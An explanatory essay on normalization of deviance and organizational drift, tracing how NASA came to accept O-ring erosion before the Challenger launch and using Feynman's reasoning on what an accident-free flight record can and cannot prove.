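# Normalization of deviance and organizational drift toward the boundary of safe operation

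## What normalization of deviance means and where the idea came from

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The temperature at the launch site that morning was 36°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that, hours before lift-off, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. NASA had been finding damaged O-rings on returning shuttles for years and had kept flying.

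Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process in which an organization gradually redefines a departure from its own safety standard as acceptable because no disaster has followed. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan wrote that NASA's engineers and managers together arrived at a view of their situation that let them keep flying as though all was well, although they "continually faced evidence that something was wrong". This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest, because each decision can look reasonable to a careful person who compares it with the one before.

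### The terms

Driving a car illustrates most of the related terms. An anomaly is an observation that the design or the standard rules out, such as a brake warning light that comes on just after the car has been serviced. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not, such as a car stopping a hand's width from a cyclist. The baseline is the standard against which someone judges a new observation. A driver who hears the brakes grind can compare the noise with the silence of a new car or with last week's grinding. Today's noise will usually seem fine if the driver compares it with last week's.

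The boundary of safe operation is the limit beyond which people can no longer keep an activity under control. For a car on a wet bend, it is the speed at which the tyres lose their grip. No sign marks that speed, so drivers usually discover it by exceeding it. The safety margin is the distance between the boundary and the way people actually operate, which here is the gap between the speed at which the tyres would slip and the car's actual speed. Production pressure is the demand to produce, keep to schedule and save money, which competes with safety. For a commuter, it may simply be the need to get to work on time. Drift is the gradual movement of ordinary work toward the boundary through many small, locally reasonable changes, as when a commuter takes the bend a little faster each month because she is late and had no trouble the day before.

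A driver getting used to a brake warning light is an example of normalization of deviance. The light comes on, and a mechanic finds a damp sensor and dries it. Three weeks later the light comes back on a rainy day, and the driver keeps driving because she now has an explanation for it. By spring she regards the light as a quirk of the car. She never decided to drive with bad brakes, and the light may really mean nothing, but it would look the same to her if the brakes were failing.

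### Where the idea came from

Before Vaughan, the British sociologist Barry Turner noticed that disasters take years to develop. He studied the reports of public inquiries into accidents and disasters in Britain, and published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. The review article *Barry Turner* reproduces his sequence of stages. An organization begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions that fit those beliefs. During the next stage, which Turner called the incubation period, events that conflict with the beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. Then a precipitating event exposes the hidden problems and the harm begins. Rescuers improvise, and afterwards people revise their beliefs about the hazard, often through an inquiry.

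Turner also asked why the warning events go unnoticed for so long. Some of his answers concern people's beliefs. They hold rigid assumptions, fix on a "decoy" problem that hides a larger one, and dismiss complaints from outsiders. He also pointed out that information is hard to handle in a complicated situation with many parties, that precautions go out of date until nobody sees breaches of them as breaches, and that people are reluctant to fear the worst. He concluded that a single person rarely produces a disaster by a single error, because a disaster takes time and the resources of a large organization to build up. In his view, the nature of the last mistake is relatively unimportant. Later writers on safety have largely kept this conclusion about blame.

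Turner's book had few citations for years. Vaughan later credited him with discovering that disasters have long gestation periods full of early warnings, which she considered his real breakthrough. Her own study, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), asked how people at NASA came to think the O-ring damage was harmless when everyone concerned knew about it. Turner's scheme leaves this question partly open because it counts events as incubating only if people fail to perceive them or perceive them wrongly.

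To answer that, she reconstructed the decisions in order. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) lists her sources: more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives, about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews, the longest of which took eight hours. Most of the documents predate the accident, which matters because people who know the outcome tend to remember the warnings as clearer than they were. She found that engineering analysis shifted the baseline for what was acceptable. Before launch after launch, engineers treated a finding of damage as a sign of danger, analysed it, and then redefined it as an "acceptable risk". A successful flight made that acceptance a precedent for the next decision.

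The idea spread beyond sociology. In *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), an interview given when the book came out, Vaughan was already extending it to any group with habits of its own, down to the family. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigating board hired her as a consultant and staff researcher, and she recalls in *NASA Revisited* that she wrote a chapter of its report. She then compared the two accidents in *System Effects* and found the same causes in both. This second case involves the same agency and the same vehicle, so it does more to confirm her reading of NASA than to show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

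A separate line of work began in engineering. Jens Rasmussen had spent decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, at first designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that pressure for efficiency makes ordinary work migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Sidney Dekker, a writer on safety, popularized the idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011), and Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* traces the phrase "drift into failure" back to Rasmussen's model. Dekker has grouped normalization of deviance and drift into failure as descriptions of disaster incubation, Turner's concept.

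Vaughan explains how judgement changes, as when damage that first alarmed engineers later passed as routine. Rasmussen explains how behaviour can shift without anyone revising an opinion. The commuter on the wet bend may drive faster over time while her beliefs about safe speeds stay the same. The two processes can also feed each other, since a faster pace produces more anomalies for people to explain away, and explaining them away leaves room for a faster pace. An investigator would look for Vaughan's process in risk assessments and review papers, which record the reasons for accepting a finding, and for Rasmussen's in workloads, costs and the daily gap between instructions and practice.

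### What people confuse it with

People most often confuse normalization of deviance with deliberate rule-breaking, and Vaughan began with the same confusion. She had been collecting cases of organizational misconduct, and the presidential commission's report on Challenger seemed to describe one, in which managers under schedule pressure broke safety rules. She closely studied the three most controversial alleged violations and, in the thirteenth month of the project, discovered that all three were, in her words, "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules".

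One of Vaughan's examples is the word "waive". In 1985, after extensive O-ring damage on one mission, NASA managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the booster project manager then waived it before each of the remaining flights up to Challenger. Members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore", and were angry. Vaughan found that under NASA's procedures, a launch constraint meant that an item had to go through an extra review before flight, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded an exception once engineers had completed that review. The managers had followed the procedures, but this did them harm because it reassured them. Comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents, Vaughan observed that people at NASA were convinced that by following all the rules they had done everything possible for the safety of the mission.

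The "deviance" that NASA normalized was the hardware's departure from its expected performance, since engineers had predicted no such damage to the booster joints. The staff's conduct looked deviant only to outsiders, and only after the accident. Columbia Magazine defines the term as a process in which departures from safety protocols become ingrained, and many people use it that way, for example to describe a crew that skips a checklist. This looser sense is useful, but it omits the most unsettling part of Vaughan's finding, that an organization can follow its protocols and still have a disaster. Rasmussen gives another reason to be cautious about explaining accidents by broken rules. No instruction can foresee every local circumstance, so workers never follow instructions to the letter, and after any accident an investigator will easily find someone who broke a formal rule by doing what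 everybody did.

The "amoral calculator", a term Vaughan took from the legal scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz, is closely related to the rule-breaker. This manager knows that an action is illegal or harmful, weighs the gain against the likely penalty, and goes ahead if the gain is larger. Some managers do act this way. Executives in a price-fixing case in the electrical equipment industry admitted they had known they were breaking the law, and documents from the Ford Pinto case compared the cost of redesigning a car with a monetary value for the lives the redesign would save. Vaughan conceded that the model may fit many decisions, but objected that researchers had assumed it far more often than they had tested it. She cited Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

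Vaughan argued that the people at NASA believed Challenger's flight would succeed, so the launch was not a calculated decision to accept harm, although it looked like one at first. The shuttle program was short of money and needed a high flight rate to earn income from commercial satellites, and managers launched over the objections of engineers. Vaughan agreed that the pressure played a critical role in the decision. But the engineers who opposed the launch had themselves helped write the earlier assessments that found the joints acceptable. She thought the commission had missed this partly because of whom it heard. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the conference call on the eve of the launch, it called the seven who had opposed launching and none of those in favour.

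The remedy depends on which reading is right. Heavier penalties should deter a calculating manager, but they do little to deter one who sees no violation. If an organization replaces only the managers in charge, their successors will inherit the same precedents and schedule.

The word "normal" also leads people to confuse Vaughan's idea with Charles Perrow's. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow, an American sociologist prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that no one foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with so little slack that nobody can step in before the trouble spreads, much as one late train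 can quickly upset a crowded timetable. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they arise from the system itself, whereas Vaughan used the word to describe how insiders had come to see the damage.

The O-ring failure fits Perrow's pattern badly because it involved one known part that had been giving the same kind of warning for years, not a surprising combination of small faults. Perrow's own claims were also narrower than his title suggests. He attributed a substantial minority of the accidents he studied to interacting small failures, and he later wrote that the vast majority of disasters have organizational and, in the end, sociocultural causes, a view compatible with Turner's and Vaughan's. The posthumous second edition of Turner's book, completed by Nick Pidgeon, added the criticism that complexity and coupling are hard to apply in practice and may not be independent. Preventing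 an accident that comes from the structure of a technology means redesigning the technology or giving it up, whereas an accident that incubates leaves years in which somebody could step in. Vaughan thought that both shuttle accidents might have been prevented, but she told Davies that a fail-safe organization is as impossible as a fail-safe shuttle.

### The four parts of the process

Vaughan traced NASA's slide to three conditions and argued that none would have been enough alone. She called them the production of culture, meaning how a working group builds shared beliefs about risk; the culture of production, meaning the priority on cost and schedule that everyone takes for granted; and structural secrecy. Her account of belief has two steps, so the process has four parts when those steps are counted separately.

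Normalization of deviance starts when people reclassify an anomaly. They observe something the design ruled out, explain it, set a tolerance for it, and then document it as expected. Each safe return seems to confirm the explanation, although safe returns could also continue for a long while if the explanation were wrong and the margin thin. Meanwhile, production pressure erodes the margin. It more often leaves people without the time or money to study an ambiguous problem that the system appears to tolerate than orders them to be unsafe.

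The last part is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from the people who could use it to stop all this, without anyone hiding it. A family doctor, a pharmacist and a hospital can each know one fact about a patient's medicines without any of them knowing about the dangerous combination. Senior NASA officials knew that the O-rings were being damaged, but they depended on the project's engineers to tell them what the damage meant, and by then the engineers had concluded that it was safe to fly.

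## How O-ring damage became acceptable at NASA, 1977 to 1986

Each of the shuttle's two boosters carried its solid fuel in four steel cases, which crews at the Kennedy Space Center stacked end to end before launch. Engineers called the joints between these cases "field joints". The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded that the lowest field joint of the right booster had leaked.

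At a field joint, the rim of the upper case, called the tang, slid into the clevis, a U-shaped channel on the rim of the lower case. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster to close the gap between tang and clevis, and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and press the primary ring into the gap. The secondary ring sat behind the primary in case it failed.

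The design therefore required that hot gas never touch the rings and that one ring hold if the other failed. NASA had set the second requirement in June 1977, when it ruled that most shuttle systems must be at least "fail-safe", meaning able to suffer one failure and still end the mission successfully. By the time Challenger flew, NASA had accepted departures from both requirements.

### The backup ring, 1977 to 1983

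The Presidential Commission's record begins with a 1977 test in which engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, used water to pressurize a case to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They had calculated that pressure would tighten the joint, but the tang and the clevis bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch at the primary O-ring. This movement, called joint rotation, could also lift the metal off the secondary O-ring.

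Thiokol's engineers did not expect serious trouble from the gap and planned no tests to settle the matter. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In October 1977 he called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the tang. He then drafted two memos that John Miller, a branch chief at Marshall, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Investigators found no reply to either memo. Ray also took the test data to an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff thought the joint put too much demand on the ring and suggested considering another type of seal.

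Thiokol and Marshall kept the design and fitted larger rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the joint. In November 1980, NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", its category for a part whose total failure could kill the crew but which had a backup. But the entry included the caveat that nobody knew whether the backup, the secondary ring, would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum.

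Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right, and on December 17 they removed the R from the joint's criticality rating. The joint now officially had no dependable backup. That broke the fail-safe rule, so the boosters needed a waiver to fly. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a few days before the sixth shuttle flight. Two shuttle managers told investigators that he signed it to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied this, and said that people in the program had thought the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had".

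The new rating barely changed how people thought about the joint. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program when NASA approved the waiver, testified that he had assumed the backup O-ring would work unless small variations in the parts added up badly. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for keeping the design, said he had hoped his data would get the 1R rating restored. Staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept writing "1R" in the joint's problem-tracking documents long after the change.

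### The first erosion, 1981 to 1984

The other requirement, that hot gas should never touch the rings, had already been violated in flight. After the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring in a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inch. This was the deepest damage ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Any erosion was an anomaly under the design, yet nobody raised the damage at the headquarters review before the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

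Damage stayed rare for two years. In February 1984, mission 41-B returned with one burned ring in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint, where the booster's nozzle meets the case. Thiokol filed a problem report, so the engineers now needed an explicit reason to fly again. They blamed small holes in the putty that let a jet of hot gas strike the ring. Thiokol calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and in a laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inch had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall recorded that the damage was therefore "not a constraint to future launches", and on March 30, 1984, headquarters approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur. Alton Keel, questioning witnesses for the commission, later pointed out that the two figures left a safety margin of about 5%.

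Some engineers objected at the time. Keith Coates of Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown that an eroded ring would seal. George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the joint on the Titan III, the Air Force rocket on which Thiokol had based its design. The Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the gas away from its single ring. NASA's deputy administrator asked for a formal review of the seals by the end of May 1984, but Thiokol did not deliver its final answer until August 1985.

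Meanwhile, the leak test was making the damage more common. After assembling a joint, technicians blew air between the two rings, but at low pressure the putty could mask a bad seal. Thiokol and NASA therefore raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty. One of the first nine flights had field-joint damage or leakage, but after the change more than half of flights did. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with problems rose from 12% to 88%. Witnesses from both organizations said they had known about this side effect. They accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each joint had passed its leak test.

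### Vaughan's cycle

Vaughan found the same five steps in each of these decisions: a signal of potential danger appeared, someone in authority officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, someone in authority officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Two episodes from 1985 show the steps clearly.

| Step | Flight 51-C | Flight 51-B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal of danger | January 24: the joints are at 53°F, the coldest yet. Hot gas passes the primary ring in two field joints, and heat reaches a secondary ring for the first time. | June 25: engineers open a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring has lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; the secondary has lost 0.032 inch. |
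| Official acknowledgement | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, orders a summary of all past erosion for the next flight's review. | Mulloy places a launch constraint on the boosters. |
| Review of evidence | Thiokol names cold as a factor and finds the damage consistent with its earlier data. | Thiokol and Marshall blame a leak check at too low a pressure and prescribe a higher one. |
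| Official acceptance | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but acceptable"; headquarters agrees to fly. | Headquarters clears the next flight, and Mulloy waives the constraint. |
| Launch | April 12 | July 29 |

In the first episode, the reviewers judged the new damage against earlier damage. Under the original standard, gas should never have reached the seal that it burned past, but Thiokol's 18-page briefing placed 51-C within the existing record of erosion. Before the matter reached headquarters on February 21, Marshall cut the briefing to a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart listed two reasons for accepting the risk, the short exposure to gas and the joint's redundancy. It cited the March 1984 review as its authority, so an earlier acceptance had become the baseline. Redundancy was again a reason to fly, although NASA had officially stopped treating the joint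 as redundant two years earlier.

The second episode, on 51-B, was harder to fit into past experience. The loss of 0.171 inch was nearly double the 0.090 that Thiokol had once called the maximum and more than double its newer estimate of 0.070. It was also a near miss, since only the secondary ring had held back the gas. Mulloy explained that the limit applied only to a primary ring that had sealed, and this one never had. Engineers could then treat the damage as a separate fault with its own cure and leave their figures for the field joints unchanged. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why the failed analysis of the nozzle joint had not cast doubt on the analysis of the field joint. Mulloy answered that the stronger leak check now guaranteed a ring capable of sealing, and that the field joints already had that check. At the headquarters review, nobody mentioned that the damage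 had exceeded the prediction.

To waive the constraint for each of the next six flights, Mulloy had to confirm that the latest findings lay within the program's "experience base" and that the old justification still held. Robert Hotz, another commission member, suggested to him that the criteria for flight had gone up as the damage went up, and Mulloy agreed.

The cycle is hard for engineers to recognize while they are in it, because they are supposed to revise their expectations when tests give them reason to. The reviewers of 1984 and 1985 ran tests and calculated margins, but they did not go back and ask whether a joint that let hot gas reach its seals met the original requirement.

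### Why nobody broke the cycle

Through the production of culture, the first of Vaughan's three causes, the booster engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol came to agree on figures for acceptable erosion, and they started later decisions from those figures. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who later argued hardest against launching Challenger, testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, because in bench tests the secondary ring kept contact for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Mulloy took over the booster project in November 1982, a year after the first erosion, so he inherited part of this reasoning.

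The second cause, the culture of production, goes back to the choice of contractor. In 1973, NASA's evaluators rated Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and verification, but its bid was the cheapest. The selecting officials judged that its technical weaknesses were easy to correct and did not justify paying more. This was ordinary government contracting, and nobody involved had to think of it as trading safety for money. In the summer of 1985, Thiokol formed a task force to fix the seals while flights continued. Its members had to compete with the rest of the plant for help and fill in the usual paperwork. Robert Ebeling, a manager on the task force, opened his report of October 1 with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team was producing more instructional paper than engineering data.

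Structural secrecy, the third cause, came partly from the reviews. Staff at Marshall gave up to five successive briefings before a flight, then briefed headquarters, and at each stage they tended to report only what they considered unsettled. Because they had classified O-ring erosion as acceptable, they did not report it as an anomaly to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program from Houston. He told the Presidential Commission that his office's system for tracking problems from flight to flight had therefore never flagged it.

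Marshall's problem tracking also failed. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its records, although the task force had not solved it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, said Marshall's engineering director wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months. Rogers asked him why he would close a problem he was still working on. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell replied. A clerk at Marshall marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it, the list for Challenger's review showed no open constraint.

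### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

High winds postponed the launch on January 27, and the forecast for the next morning's planned launch time was about 26°F. Early in the afternoon of the 27th, a Marshall manager asked whether Thiokol had any concerns about the cold. Ebeling gathered the engineers in Utah, who were adamant that the temperature was far below any they had data for. He telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who arranged for the engineers to present their case and asked that the recommendation come from engineering rather than program management.

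On a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern, Thiokol's engineers favoured waiting until at least noon to launch. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of shuttle projects at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to report them to higher management.

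The main call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be stiffer and slower to seal, and compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed late, the joint might already have rotated too far for the secondary to help. He described the soot that 51-C had left between the rings as black as coal. Someone objected that a flight launched at 75°F had also left soot. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

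The 53°F limit came from 51-C, the coldest flight up to then, which had returned with some of the worst seal damage in the program. Even the engineers who wanted to stop the Challenger launch had based their limit on a flight whose damage NASA had already accepted. They had no data to show that 53°F was safe and 50°F was not.

Mulloy told them that their evidence did not change the reasoning for flying the shuttle. He testified that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, that 24 missions had flown without one, and that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, which it might delay until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, said he could not recommend launching, then asked for five minutes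 off the line.

The break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, a structures engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they felt that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, decided among themselves. They relied on tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch cut away, which they took to be three times the worst earlier damage. It was about 2.4 times the 0.053 inch of damage found in 1981. They also relied on the secondary ring being in position to seal if the primary did not.

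In Florida, McDonald was arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz that nobody had properly qualified the booster even at 40°F. He told them that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The argument that night depended on who had the burden of proof. In a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready, and NASA looked for weaknesses. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund told the commission that he had noticed the reversal only some days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that he could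 not have proved the seals would fail, since five of them had held even on Challenger.

Mulloy saw Thiokol as asking to change an established rule at the last minute, and people who propose a change usually have to justify it. But flying with eroding seals was the established practice only because earlier reviews had accepted the damage. If anyone had held the joint to its original requirements, NASA would have had to justify flying.

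The next morning, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice from the launch tower would strike it. Its representatives told NASA they could not assure that it was safe to fly, but several NASA officials did not take that as a refusal. The commission ruled out ice as a cause of the accident and found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but observed that NASA again seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

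Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone shortly before midnight about the booster recovery ships. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings because he considered the issue resolved at his own level. Aldrich, the launch director, the head of the Kennedy center and the headquarters official in charge of shuttle flights all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning.

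### The Commission, the engineers and Vaughan

The Presidential Commission blamed the launch decision mostly on management and communication. It thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticized Marshall's managers for keeping serious problems to themselves, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Its view of the earlier years was close to Vaughan's. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk, apparently because they had "got away with it last time". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the verdict more harshly, as a finding that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

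The testimony supports much of this explanation. William Lucas, Marshall's director, learned at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had objected and that the matter had been settled. He said he would have opposed the launch if he had known how many engineers were against it. The launch director said that if he had known of the recommendation, he would not have launched with the joints below 53°F. The explanation fits less well with a briefing on August 19, 1985, when managers from Thiokol and Marshall presented the full history of O-ring damage to headquarters. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to continue flying. Five more missions flew before Challenger. Headquarters had been told most of the facts about erosion, but little about the cold.

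Boisjoly and McDonald thought managers had overridden a danger that engineers had plainly described. The best evidence for their view is Boisjoly's memo to Lund of July 31, 1985. In it, he called flying without fear of failure a "mistakenly accepted position" and warned that if what happened on 51-B happened in a field joint, the secondary ring might not hold and people could die. Their view is also supported by the fact that the four managers in Utah made the decision without polling the engineers. According to the Online Ethics Center's case materials, Boisjoly described Mason as pressing for the launch, and Ebeling, who did not confront management that night, said on television ten years later that he should have done more.

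But the engineers had also taken part in accepting O-ring damage earlier. McDonald had signed the letter of December 10, 1985, asking Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although he noted that a full solution was some time away. Mulloy and Hardy said McDonald's only comment on the open line before the break was that the secondary ring would be in position to seal, which Hardy took as support for launching. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching, but acknowledged that some colleagues later said they would have supported the decision. He also accepted that managers were entitled to weigh an engineer's advice and decide against it, and called this decision "very tough".

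Vaughan's account explains why so many people who knew about the damage kept approving flights. Columbia Magazine quotes her conclusion that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced". Several facts suggest that the managers did not know the joint was likely to fail. A Marshall manager had raised the question of cold himself, and Hardy refused to launch if the contractor objected. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported the officials' explanation that the engineers' data "didn't hold together". The data did look inconclusive that evening, partly because the people on the call compared only the flights with damaged seals and left out the undamaged ones, nearly all of which had launched in warm weather.

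Two things count against Vaughan's account. First, some people never adopted the shared definition of acceptable risk. Ray disputed Thiokol's measurements of the joint for years, and Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. Second, people did not always follow the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program office in Houston, and the commission found that Marshall had not done so. Reporting lines may explain this failure without anyone having hidden anything, but it still broke procedure.

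Second, the launch went beyond what the group had accepted. The group judged findings by whether they lay within past experience, and a launch at around 30°F did not. Normalization of deviance explains why people tolerated erosion at 53°F and above, and why Boisjoly's warning sounded to NASA like an argument about a familiar problem. It explains less well why managers agreed to launch at more than 20 degrees below their coldest flight on the basis of a few tests. Production pressure and the reversed burden of proof must explain more of that decision, which brings Vaughan's account closer to the engineers' than her rejection of misconduct might suggest.

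The competing explanations of the launch decision are hardest to separate in Lund's case. He had received Boisjoly's memo, had written in August 1985 that a leak at any of the joints would be "catastrophic", and had presented the recommendation not to launch. He changed his mind within about half an hour. The engineers saw him as an executive giving way to a customer. In Vaughan's theory, he had long accepted flawed seals and now lacked the quantitative data to reject them. Lund's own explanation was that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, and that he had never before heard Marshall's people argue the other way.

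## What a run without accidents proves, and what people conclude from it

The 24 shuttle missions that Mulloy cited on the eve of the Challenger launch had all brought their crews home, but NASA could learn almost nothing from that record about a danger that causes an accident once in a hundred flights.

### What 24 clean flights can rule out

Suppose every flight has the same probability p of ending in disaster, independent of the other flights. The probability of surviving one flight is 1 − p, so the probability of surviving 24 in a row is (1 − p)^24. If the risk were 20% per flight, a program would have less than a 1% chance of completing 24 flights without a disaster. At 5% its chance would be 29%, and at 1% it would be 79%. A clean record of that length is therefore good reason to reject a risk of 20%, but hardly any reason to doubt a risk of 1%.

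Statisticians summarize a clean record with an upper bound, the risk at which that record would have had only a 5% chance of happening. The shuttle's first 24 flights were safe, so the bound is the solution to (1 − p)^24 = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation, in this case 12.5%. The bound is the highest constant risk that still fits the record reasonably well, not a best guess at the risk. A person who knew only that the shuttle had flown 24 times safely could not rule out that it would kill its crew on one flight in nine.

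The same equation gives the number of accident-free trials needed to support a claim about safety. To support a claim, with the same confidence, that the risk per flight was below 1%, NASA would have needed 299 flights in a row without a loss. For a risk below 1 in 100,000, it would have needed about 300,000, which would take more than 33,000 years at the 1985 pace of nine launches a year.

### The managers' number and the engineers' number

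Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's managers the very low ones. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

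The 24 clean flights did very little to settle the disagreement. A clean record was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had a 79% chance if the engineers were right, so it was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate. Someone who first found the two estimates equally believable should have become about 56% confident in the managers' estimate. The loss of the 25th flight was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' estimate, and it should have cut that person's confidence in the managers' estimate to about 1 in 800. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

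The managers could not have got their figure from flights, so Feynman looked for its source. In a 1985 study of the risk of launching a plutonium power supply on the shuttle, NASA officials had argued that because the vehicle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also wrote that crewed programs relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". NASA had given up numerical risk estimates during the Apollo program, when the results were embarrassingly pessimistic. The successful moon landings then seemed to show that the pessimism had been wrong.

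The flight record of solid-fuel rockets was a better guide to the risk. Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for public safety during launches, had counted nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early design errors that engineers later fixed and put the rate for mature rockets at perhaps 1 in 50. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled this risk.

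Feynman made a similar calculation for the shuttle's three main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly on test stands, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, so engineers were evidently finding and fixing faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds meant a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He added that known but unsolved faults would raise the figure.

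Engineers also disagreed with one another about the risk of engine failure. Managers again said 1 in 100,000 and Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, but engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Engineers with access to the same machine differed by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because few of them were counting the same things.

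A system can also be risky even when each of its parts is unlikely to fail. *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, cited reports that the shuttle Discovery had 1,232 parts whose individual failure could end a mission. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail was 1.22%. To reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000, each part would have had to fail less than once in 120 million flights.

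### What counts as a failure

An organization can also lengthen its run of successes by changing what it counts as a failure. Feynman found this in the certification of the turbine blades in the engines' high-pressure fuel pumps. NASA seems to have borrowed its certification rule from civil aviation. The rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify, and it counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA had already loosened the rule by applying it to separate components, because it kept replacing major parts of the engines.

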